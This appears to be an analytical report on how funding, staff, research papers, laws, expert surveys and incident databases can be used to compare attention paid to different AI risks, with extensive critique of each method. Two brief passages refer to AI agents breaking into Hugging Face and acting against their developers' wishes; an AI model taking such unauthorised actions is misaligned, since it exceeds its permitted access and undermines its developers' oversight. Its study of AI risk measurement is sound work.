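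Turning that percentage into dollars requires a lot of guesswork. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, and 6% of it would be $537 million. But the total probably includes the cost of running Claude for customers, which isn't research. If research accounted for a fifth of the total, safety's share would be about $107 million. Neither estimate includes salaries, and the percentage comes from one week in July, which may not be typical.

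Even the lower figure, doubled to cover a year, would exceed the 2025 giving of every funder in Manifund's table except Coefficient. Leaving out companies' internal work could therefore badly distort estimates of spending, particularly for the MIT domain on AI system safety. It is also unclear what to count as safety spending. Work that stops a model from ignoring instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so a company could reasonably record the cost as either safety or product development.

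A great deal is spent on preventing fraud and cyberattacks, but hardly anyone separates the part due to AI. When a bank improves its checks on callers, the same software protects it from both cloned voices and ordinary impostors. Government spending also combines the two. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reports a proposal to cut about $707 million from the main civilian cyberdefence agency in the United States. Congress may well change the proposal, but the proposed cut is larger than the total of Manifund's column for 2025.

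Some cybersecurity spending should count as spending on AI risk, because better defences also stop attackers who use AI, but counting all of it would include far too much. Researchers could instead count only projects that exist because of AI, such as deepfake detectors. That rule would probably understate the effort against these risks, but researchers could apply it consistently.

### Money that passes through several hands

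Adding governments and companies to the list creates new double counting. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. It puts the fund's total at £27 million and its first round at 60 awards. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the fund, and Manifund lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund among the other backers. Adding the fund's £27 million to the backers' own totals would count much of it twice.

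Some money passes through a longer chain of organisations. Schmidt Sciences helps fund the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropies set up in 2023, and that fund supports the research organisation FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both the fund and Schmidt Sciences among FAR.AI's supporters. The same dollar could therefore appear in Schmidt's giving, in the AI Safety Fund's grants and in FAR.AI's income.

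The usual solution is to count each dollar at only one point. Counting at the original donor avoids duplicates but reveals little about the work funded, because donors to a shared fund often don't know which projects it will choose. Counting at the final recipient makes it much clearer which risk the money addresses, but would require records from hundreds of organisations, many of which publish nothing. Manifund's grant database, Trace, covers over 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion since 2007, but its named grants account for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving.

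### Grants that belong to no single risk

Even a complete list of grants with no duplicates would be hard to sort by risk, because much of the money pays for methods and people instead of solutions to a particular problem.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, can apply to several risks. A tool that shows why a model gave an answer might reveal that the model has a hidden goal, that a hiring model relies on applicants' ethnicity, or that a chatbot has memorised someone's medical records. These problems belong to three different MIT domains. Researchers may not know in advance which use will succeed, so asking them to name the risk in their funding applications wouldn't help much.

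Similarly, a team that builds a reliable evaluation for AI agents can use it to look for hacking skills, dangerous biological knowledge or a tendency to deceive users. But some evaluations focus on a specific risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Four have titles that name biological threats or cybersecurity, such as Faculty AI's automated tests for biosecurity risks. Others are much more general, including a study of how AI systems might discipline one another. The announcement doesn't list the amount each project received, so the total for each risk can't be calculated, even for this small fund.

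Support for whole organisations is the hardest to assign to a particular risk. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, $25.6 million over three years for general support. BlueDot can spend it on courses, staff or offices, and a graduate might work on loss of control for two years and then move to bioweapons. FAR.AI's $30 million will pay for research on deception and robustness, but also for fellowships, workshops and a policy team.

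These grants make up a substantial share of the funding. Coefficient's $351 million covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, all of which can serve several risks at once. Researchers could divide such grants among categories by a fixed rule, but the results would then depend partly on the rule.

### Lower and upper bounds by risk

The table below combines the figures for 2026, in millions of dollars. It spreads multi-year pledges evenly across their years, and the British budget is for the year that began in April. The upper bounds include only announced money, so actual spending could exceed them in every row.

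| Risk group | Lower bound | Upper bound, known sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks and general AI safety | 1,290 | 2,040 | AI companies' internal work; EU AI Office; research councils |
| Jobs, democracy, education and culture | 8 | 100 | Retraining budgets; other foundations; the OpenAI Foundation's economic programme |
| Health in low- and middle-income countries | 0 | 30 | Health ministries and aid agencies |
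| Fraud and cyberattacks | unknown | unknown | Banks, security firms and cyberdefence agencies |
| Discrimination | unknown | unknown | Civil rights groups and regulators |
| Children's safety | unknown | unknown | Child protection charities; part of the OpenAI Foundation's programme |
| Environmental harm | unknown | unknown | Energy and water regulators; data centre operators |

The lower bound in the first row is the bulletin's cautious figure of $1.2 billion, plus $78 million for Britain's institute and $11 million for CAISI. The upper bound uses the bulletin's full total and all $55 million of NIST's AI money, and adds about $55 million from NVIDIA and Mercor. In the second row, the lower bound is what Humanity AI's shared fund had granted by May, and the upper bound is a fifth of the coalition's pledge. A few million dollars of general AI safety money probably also helps with the risks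 further down the table.

Based on these numbers alone, catastrophic risks and general AI safety would receive at least 90% of the money. That share is so high mostly because philanthropists who fund AI safety keep fairly good public lists of their grants, while banks and labour ministries have no reason to label their spending by AI risk. If the fraud and cyberattack row contained just $707 million, the size of the proposed cut to one American agency, the share could fall to about 60%.

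## Counting staff, research papers and laws

Grants mostly pay for people's work, so a count of staff is a useful check on the funding figures. It can also include people missing from funders' lists, such as safety researchers at AI companies. But staff lists are no better sorted by risk than budgets are, so researchers who want a breakdown by risk count documents instead, mainly research papers and laws.

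### The 2025 staff count

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed public estimate of the AI safety workforce in September 2025. He estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in other work.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web. He looked at each organisation's website, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, and intuitively guessed how many people worked full-time on safety. His lists contain about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 others. Some of the largest entries are Britain's AI Security Institute (75 people across both lists), the European Union's AI Office (50) and Anthropic (40). The guess for the AI Office looks about right, since more than 40 people work in its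 safety unit.

The growth since 2022 is more doubtful than the total. Organisations founded in 2023 or later have only about 200 of the non-technical staff. The other 290 or so work at organisations most of which already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted 100 non-technical staff in total. Some of these organisations have surely grown, but he also included more of them in the second count, which accounts for part of the fivefold increase.

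### Who is missing

Most of the readers' objections suggest the total is too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, so academics who work on safety but don't use the label are missing. Even for the Berkeley centre, which is on the list, the researcher estimated 18 technical staff, compared with McAleese's 10. McAleese agreed that his method leaves out many people who contribute to the field.

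Conference papers support this objection. Of roughly 2,300 AI safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, only about 600 have an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but even allowing for that, around 70% of the papers have no such link.

The count includes especially few Chinese researchers. The technical list has only one clearly Chinese entry, a group of 10 at Peking University. Yet according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of the world's English-language articles on AI safety between 2019 and 2024, compared with 21% for authors at American organisations.

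The estimates for AI companies may be even further off. McAleese lists 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including policy staff. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made her own rough estimate. She wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. It also puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, compared with McAleese's 25.

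The eightfold difference between the two estimates probably comes from different definitions of safety work, since hiring in the six months between them can't explain it. Mentat notes that the column doesn't specify which jobs count, and a total that includes moderators who remove abusive content would be much higher than one limited to alignment researchers. Using Olson's figure for the companies would raise McAleese's total to about 1,370.

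Some of his other entries are probably too high. He lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member of staff thought only about a quarter of the work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. If the count covers only those risks, 25 is probably too high, but a comparison of all AI risks should also include people who study discrimination or the future of work.

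Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen when he updated the count. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he estimated more than 100 for the same year. If later updates raise the 2025 figure just as much, the true number of technical staff would be between 900 and 1,200. But part of the increase comes from a change in method. The newer model counts each organisation at its current size from the year it was founded, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

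The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a higher estimate of "several thousand people", including researchers at universities and major AI companies, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. Funding is another reason to think 1,100 may be low. The $566 million that AI safety funders reported for 2025 would come to about half a million dollars for each of the 1,100 people, even though companies and governments pay many of them. Multi-year grants inflate that figure, however.

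As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full update of McAleese's count. The field has probably grown a lot, because research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026. If a quarter of them found jobs in AI safety, the field would be about 50% larger than in McAleese's count.

### Staff sorted by method

Even an accurate headcount of this kind wouldn't show how many people work on each risk, because McAleese sorted technical organisations by research method and gave each only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's technical staff are under interpretability, although the company does many other kinds of safety research. About a third of the technical total is in a miscellaneous category. The non-technical categories, such as governance, advocacy and forecasting, are no more specific about risks.

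Only one category clearly names a risk. It is "lock-in", the danger that harmful values or institutions become permanent, and it has two people.

A survey could fill this gap by asking the organisations on McAleese's lists, which number fewer than 120, to estimate how their staff divide their time among the seven MIT domains. Interpretability researchers would find this difficult, since their tools may help with several risks, but even rough estimates would be better than assigning whole organisations to one method.

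### What researchers list as risks

The documents behind the MIT list, 65 classifications of AI risks mostly from research, are already sorted by risk. The table below compares how often they mention each domain with how often American news articles do. The research figures come from *Regulating AI* and the news figures from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*.

| Domain | Classifications that mention it | Rank | News articles that mention it | Rank |
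|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 76% | 1 | 37.4% | 1 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | 2 | 20.1% | 4 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | 3 | 31.1% | 2 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 4 | 20.2% | 3 |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 5 | 14.4% | 6 |
| Human-computer interaction | 49% | 6 | 9.2% | 7 |
| Misinformation | 46% | 7 | 19.5% | 5 |

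The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. But the top five domains in the research column are only eight percentage points apart, or about five documents, so a few more classifications could easily change their order.

These figures are also a poor measure of how much work anyone does on each risk. People who list AI risks want the list to be complete, so they include a risk even if hardly anyone studies it. The percentages show which risks researchers recognise, so they measure expert attention more than resources.

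### AI safety's share of AI research

Counting ordinary research papers comes closer to measuring effort. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model assigned each paper one main subject based on its title and abstract. AI safety's share grew from 0.5% (about 35 papers) in 2020 to 6.4% (about 1,290) in 2025, overtaking that of AI ethics.

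A similar count across three machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 count was made before that year's NeurIPS.

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords at many of the same conferences and got about 12% for 2025, nearly twice the three-conference figure. The relative difference was much greater for 2022, when they got 9% and the three-conference figure was 1%. Depending on the count, AI safety's share of AI research therefore grew either sixfold or by a third in three years.

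Their definitions explain most of this. Chalkidis and Søgaard include work on hate speech, fairness and factual errors, which was already common in 2022. The two smaller estimates mostly count research on controlling and securing highly capable AI systems, which few people submitted to these conferences before 2023. Anyone who quotes a percentage for "AI safety research" should state the definition used, because the broad one covers risks in most of the MIT domains and the narrow one covers mainly two.

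Definitions also explain some of the difference between the harms that ethics and safety papers discuss. Silva reports that direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers, and that just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. These figures support the paper's argument that safety research gives little attention to harms suffered by Black people. But the model had instructions to classify research on discrimination as ethics, and each paper could have only one subject.

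Sorting these papers by risk is harder than counting them. The three-conference count divides its safety papers into 17 topics, but most of these are methods rather than risks, as in McAleese's list. Interpretability has 657 papers, training models to behave as intended has 457, and biological risk has three. Many of the 286 papers on "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) could help to prevent a biological attack too. Researchers may also avoid publishing details of biological threats.

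Chalkidis and Søgaard sort papers by risk. In 2025 the most common areas were information hazards, by which they mean false information and factual errors, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use came third and harmful content, such as violent material, came fourth. Threats to mental health and cognition came last, with the 10 papers mentioned earlier. Two of these were about addiction and none were about deskilling.

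False information thus comes last among the MIT classifications and at or near the top in technical research. Both results are plausible. Companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots more accurate, and Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academic research tends to follow industry. Much of this research might have happened even if nobody had considered factual errors a risk. The paper did not search for socioeconomic or environmental harms, so its ranking leaves out the domain that gets the most news coverage.

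### A paper is not a dollar

Papers differ enormously in cost. One might take a student a few months on a borrowed computer, and another might need a large team and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, yet each counts as one paper. Research that produces datasets and short experiments will therefore look better funded than research that takes years, and work on policy or public education may produce no conference papers.

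Publication counts also miss work that authors post elsewhere or keep private. This matters most for AI companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers based on their titles. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at DeepMind, but it fell steadily at Anthropic.

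This doesn't show that Anthropic cut its safety research. It may have begun to publish more about its products, which would lower safety's share even if the number of safety posts kept rising. The companies' posts and papers also aren't equivalent, since a company usually has a higher bar for its front page than for an index of papers. The article calls this mismatch its biggest fault.

Paper counts are hard to compare across fields for the same reason. If fairness researchers publish twice as many papers per person as security researchers, fairness will appear to receive twice the effort even when the two fields have equal numbers of staff. Counting authors instead would reduce this problem, but many authors work on several subjects.

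### Laws and other governance documents

Laws and official guidance are a proxy for government effort. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collects them in its AGORA archive, which also includes standards and bills. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) classified more than 950 of these documents using the MIT list. In April, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update that covers more than 1,000.

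A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does the classifying. The researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET. Six documents are enough to rule out a very poor model, but too few to measure how well the chosen one recognises a risk that comes up in one law out of fifty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

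The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these subdomains as the most and least covered:

| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
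| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

"Governance failure", meaning that rules and institutions fail to keep up with AI, probably doesn't belong near the top. An earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the language model had misinterpreted the term and that this result was unusable. The newer page no longer includes that warning, but it says the model tends to overestimate coverage when a document uses governance-related language, which nearly every law does.

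Of the subdomains that AI laws cover least, AI welfare and interacting AI systems are also rare in research, each appearing in only 3% of the 65 classifications. The other three are more common in research, with 41% of the classifications mentioning the concentration of power, 38% environmental harm and 35% the devaluation of human effort. Lawmakers therefore seem to write much less about these three than researchers do, at least in laws specifically about AI.

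That last condition matters because AGORA includes only documents that directly address AI. A limit on water use at all data centres could do much to reduce AI's environmental harm, but it would not be included. The same is true of general competition law, which deals with concentrated power in every industry. Privacy and security may look better covered partly because lawmakers find it easy to add AI to existing rules on them.

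Most of the archive's documents come from the United States, mostly from the federal government, and many are only proposals. A member of Congress can introduce a bill with no chance of passing, so a count of proposals may show what politicians want to be seen doing. Enacted documents, which the online map can show separately, would be a better proxy for a government's actual effort, but counting only those would still leave Europe and Asia underrepresented.

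### What state committees wrote about

US states have passed many of the country's AI laws, and 31 states have set up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI*, released in July 2026, compares the reports that 18 of these committees had published with the 65 classifications behind the MIT list. The researchers counted every explicit mention of a risk, however brief. The table shows some of the subdomains where the reports and classifications differ most, and two where they are close.

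| Subdomain | Research classifications | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
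| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |

With only 18 reports, one more mention adds nearly six percentage points, so the small differences mean nothing. The paper's threshold for calling a difference significant is also lenient. With 24 subdomains, about five would probably cross it by chance, and five did. But the result for AI pursuing its own goals is too extreme to attribute to chance. If the two kinds of document were equally likely to mention that risk, the chance of all 18 reports leaving it out would be below one in 10,000.

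The paper also gives two different figures for the share of reports that mention cyberattacks and weapons, 13% in its text and 16% in its table. The table must be closer, because three of the 18 reports is 16.7% and no whole number of reports gives 13%.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They chose the 65 classifications because these list AI risks, while the committees had broader tasks. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted to use AI for economic growth, and ten wanted to improve government services. A committee deciding whether a state agency should use AI to process benefit claims has good reason to ask whether the system treats groups equally and whether anyone can explain its decisions. It has much less reason to discuss a system that escapes human control.

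Most of the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Committees writing now might well mention AI agents that act against their developers' wishes.

Committees may also say little about the risks they do mention. The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in different areas of the economy and government. Benefits generally scored higher. For government services, benefits received 83% of the possible points and risks received 58%. For agriculture, the reports mentioned no risks. Some committees mainly recommended setting up another committee, and many recommendations were vague, such as a call for "legal protections against misuse of AI".

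### A mention is not enforcement

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on how much each would do about 29 risks. A document gets 0 if it doesn't mention the risk, 1 if it only refers to it, 2 if it has provisions to reduce it and 3 if those provisions are also enforceable. The average score is 0.64, and only 2% of the scores are 3s. Almost all of the 3s belong to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

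The scores are one person's judgement, and the choice of 21 documents affects the averages. Even so, they show how much information is lost by simply counting mentions. Anthropic's policy for managing severe risks scores 2.3 on alignment and control, while the AI Act scores 1.3. Anthropic's policy is more detailed, but it is voluntary and the company can change it, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause. The policy scores only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's equivalent scores 0.

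A law with strong penalties may also achieve little if the regulator has too few staff to investigate. Enforcement budgets, inspections and fines would show more about a government's effort than the text of its laws, though most AI laws are too new to have produced many fines. A count of AI laws may leave out some of the most effective enforcement, because prosecutors can use ordinary fraud laws to charge someone who steals money with a cloned voice.

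## Estimating how serious each AI risk is

Suppose a risk gets 20% of the news coverage and 5% of the money. If it accounts for 5% of the harm people can expect from AI, its share of coverage is out of proportion to the harm. If it accounts for 20%, its share of funding is too small by the same standard, and if it accounts for 40%, both shares are too small. The figures for coverage and funding are identical in all three cases, so only a separate estimate of severity can tell them apart. (Even that wouldn't show where the next dollar would do the most good, because some severe risks are hard to reduce.)

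Researchers can estimate how serious an AI risk is by asking experts, counting the harm AI has already done, or collecting forecasts. So far the results differ so much that the choice of method often determines which risk ranks as the most serious.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the most detailed estimates for the MIT list. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

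Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no precautions specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

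The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations | Experts in this risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
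| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 10% or less | 71 |

The average severities differ by at most 0.05 points, so the order of these five risks means very little. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals are wide and most overlap a lot. The intervals measure only how much the average might change with another panel of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that a panel agrees closely on a wrong estimate.

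Average severity has a worse problem because each level on the scale stands for far more harm than the one below. "Substantial" harm (3), for example, means 1 to 99 deaths, and "catastrophic" harm (5) means more than a million. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3. So does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, although its expected death toll is over 500,000 instead of under 100. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the better figure to compare with spending, even though it ignores all lesser harm.

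### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The study's definition of catastrophe is much broader than human extinction. Its scale covers ten areas of harm, and an outcome counts as a catastrophe if it is severe enough in any one of them. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy would each qualify. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

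Even the higher threshold may be fairly easy to reach. If an expert added up losses over the whole period, fraud costing $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe after five years. The top level has no upper limit, so it includes both an attack that kills two million people and one that kills everyone. The panel estimated that dangerous capabilities are 1.7 times as likely as false information to cause a catastrophe, but the expected harm could differ by a much larger factor.

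The probabilities also can't be added together, because some of the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers warn against using the separate estimates to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Treating the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe as independent would put that chance at 85% or more by 2030.

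The choice of scenario also affects the ranking. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals falls by about 8 percentage points to 9%, while environmental harm stays at 12%, level with dangerous capabilities. But only 34 experts rated environmental harm, and the study didn't specify the mitigations, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another an international treaty. Business as usual is the better scenario for judging current spending because it assumes existing efforts continue.

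### Who was on the panel

The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 or so panellists presumably came through an open sign-up form or professional networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation but didn't take part. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take a long survey about its dangers, which would raise all the estimates.

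Each risk had a different group of raters, who may be especially worried about their own subject. This could distort the ranking, whereas a bias that affected every risk equally would not. If specialists in weapons are more pessimistic than specialists in discrimination, weapons will look worse even if the two risks are equally severe. The data are public, so researchers could check this by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both.

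The panel's list of top concerns avoids this problem, because everyone could choose any three of the 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The experts disagreed a good deal about what to worry about, since even the top risk received only about 9% of all choices, compared with about 4% for each risk under an even split.

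Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns but only 20th by severity. This may also be partly because all the experts could name it as a concern, but only the 111 who claimed expertise in it were eligible to rate its severity.

### What AI researchers say when asked for one worry

Extinction seems to be a much less common fear among AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed 4,260 survey responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026). One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

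The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. It used 51 categories and could put one answer in up to three. Alignment and control, which includes worries about whether AI will follow human values, was a separate category with 4.0%. Advanced AI had 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and disempowerment 1.0%. Merging all of these with existential risk would give up to 12.0%, which is more than malicious use. But merging malicious use with fraud and manipulation would give up to 13.4%, so existential risk wouldn't necessarily come first on a shorter list.

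The survey and the Delphi study conflict less than their headline results might imply. Survey respondents were asked for one worry, with no time frame or estimate of likelihood. Somebody who thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 might well answer "malicious use", especially if they have a terrorist attack in mind. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities includes such attacks, and also catastrophes that would fall far short of extinction.

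Even within the survey, answers depended on the format of the question. The use of people's data without consent was among the top three harms, along with disinformation and cybercrime, when researchers could select several from a list, but only 4.0% mentioned privacy when they had to name one worry in their own words. Many of them apparently regard it as a real problem but not the worst one.

The two groups of respondents also differ. The Delphi panel in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* consisted of people who work on AI risks, including risk managers from large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers, many of whom build AI systems or apply them in other sciences. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but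 the analysis covers only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

The survey is also older than its publication date suggests. The researchers answered it in June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and their opinions may have changed since. Their answers varied with their beliefs about the technology's future. About 5% of those who thought human-level general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

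O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask researchers for probabilities in their survey. They argue that such questions assume researchers have special knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. They have a point, since knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify someone to predict a war or a pandemic. But a list of worries can't replace an estimate of severity. If every researcher named fraud, we still wouldn't know whether it does twice as much harm as other risks or a thousand times as much. The survey is better evidence against the claim that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

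### Counting what has already gone wrong

Records of past incidents depend less on opinion. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the entries in the AI Incident Database by domain. It puts 35% of the incidents under malicious actors and 22% under AI system safety. For 2025 alone, malicious actors account for 57%. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 are frauds, scams or other manipulation of particular people.

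These counts imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, which matches the October 2025 figure in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The database had passed 1,600 incidents by the end of July 2026, so the percentages are somewhat out of date. A newer overview from the MIT AI Risk Repository has the same two domains at the top, but its text gives no percentages for them.

An earlier count of 988 classified incidents on the AI Incident Database website gives figures for more of the domains. The table compares these figures with the shares of American news coverage from 2022 to 2024.

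| Domain | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26.4% | 13.2% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| The other two domains together | at most 40 | at most 4.0% | 30.6% |

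The last row combines human-computer interaction with socioeconomic and environmental harms. Journalists write more about socioeconomic and environmental harms than about any other domain, but the MIT AI Risk Repository lists no more than three such incidents in any year. The count is low mostly because an incident has to be a particular event, and a story about fewer jobs for graduates, for example, usually doesn't describe one.

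Harms that haven't happened yet are missing for the same reason. Within AI system safety, 253 of the 261 incidents in the earlier count involved systems that were unreliable or not capable enough. At most eight involved anything else in the domain, including AI pursuing its own goals and the dangerous capabilities that the Delphi panel ranked first. A low count is good evidence that such harm has been rare so far, but little evidence of how common it will be over the next five years.

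### Why incident records can't check the news

A more serious flaw for this comparison is that incident records come largely from the news. The AI Incident Database collects press reports and combines those about the same event. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, told Booth for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that the recent rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some incidents, he said, and people submit only some of those to the database.

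Using these records to judge whether a risk gets too much coverage would therefore be circular. If newspapers ran more stories about deepfake scams, the number of recorded scams would also rise, and the coverage would look justified. The count of news coverage also depends on the database, because Allaham's team took nine of the search terms for that count from the database's reports.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI caused it, a record must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Small biases at each stage multiply. If shocking chatbot replies had a 90% chance of passing each stage and cases of growing dependence on a chatbot had a 50% chance, 53% of the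 replies would reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the dependence cases would.

The databases tend to cover some victims, companies and harms more than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says they overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, says slow harms such as emotional dependence are probably undercounted because they rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Every account in its sample comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from the child.

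Trends over time are unreliable too, and the errors can go in either direction. Growing interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists may also stop covering incidents that have become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the second effect is much stronger. Booth reports that incidents involving misinformation fell in 2025, which could mean that AI systems became more accurate or that journalists no longer reported false answers.

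Even in aviation, where accidents are well documented, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026). Aviation researchers can check press reports against official accident records, but AI has no equivalent records that cover most kinds of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* instead uses Google search data to try to separate real changes in risk from bursts of public interest.

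The editors' research can also change the share of incidents in each group. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), political and civic influence accounts for 25 of the 148 incidents added between May and July, making it the second-largest of ten groups. Fourteen of the 25 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around its election and searched the local press for earlier cases. Without those 14, the group would have 11 incidents and tie for sixth. Atherton warns readers not to treat the size of a group as a measure of how often that harm occurs.

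### Other databases and the size of each harm

A larger database doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to combine 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18% of its classifications, and fraud made up 12%. The MIT tracker has hardly any cyberattacks, and fraud makes up roughly 27% of its incidents.

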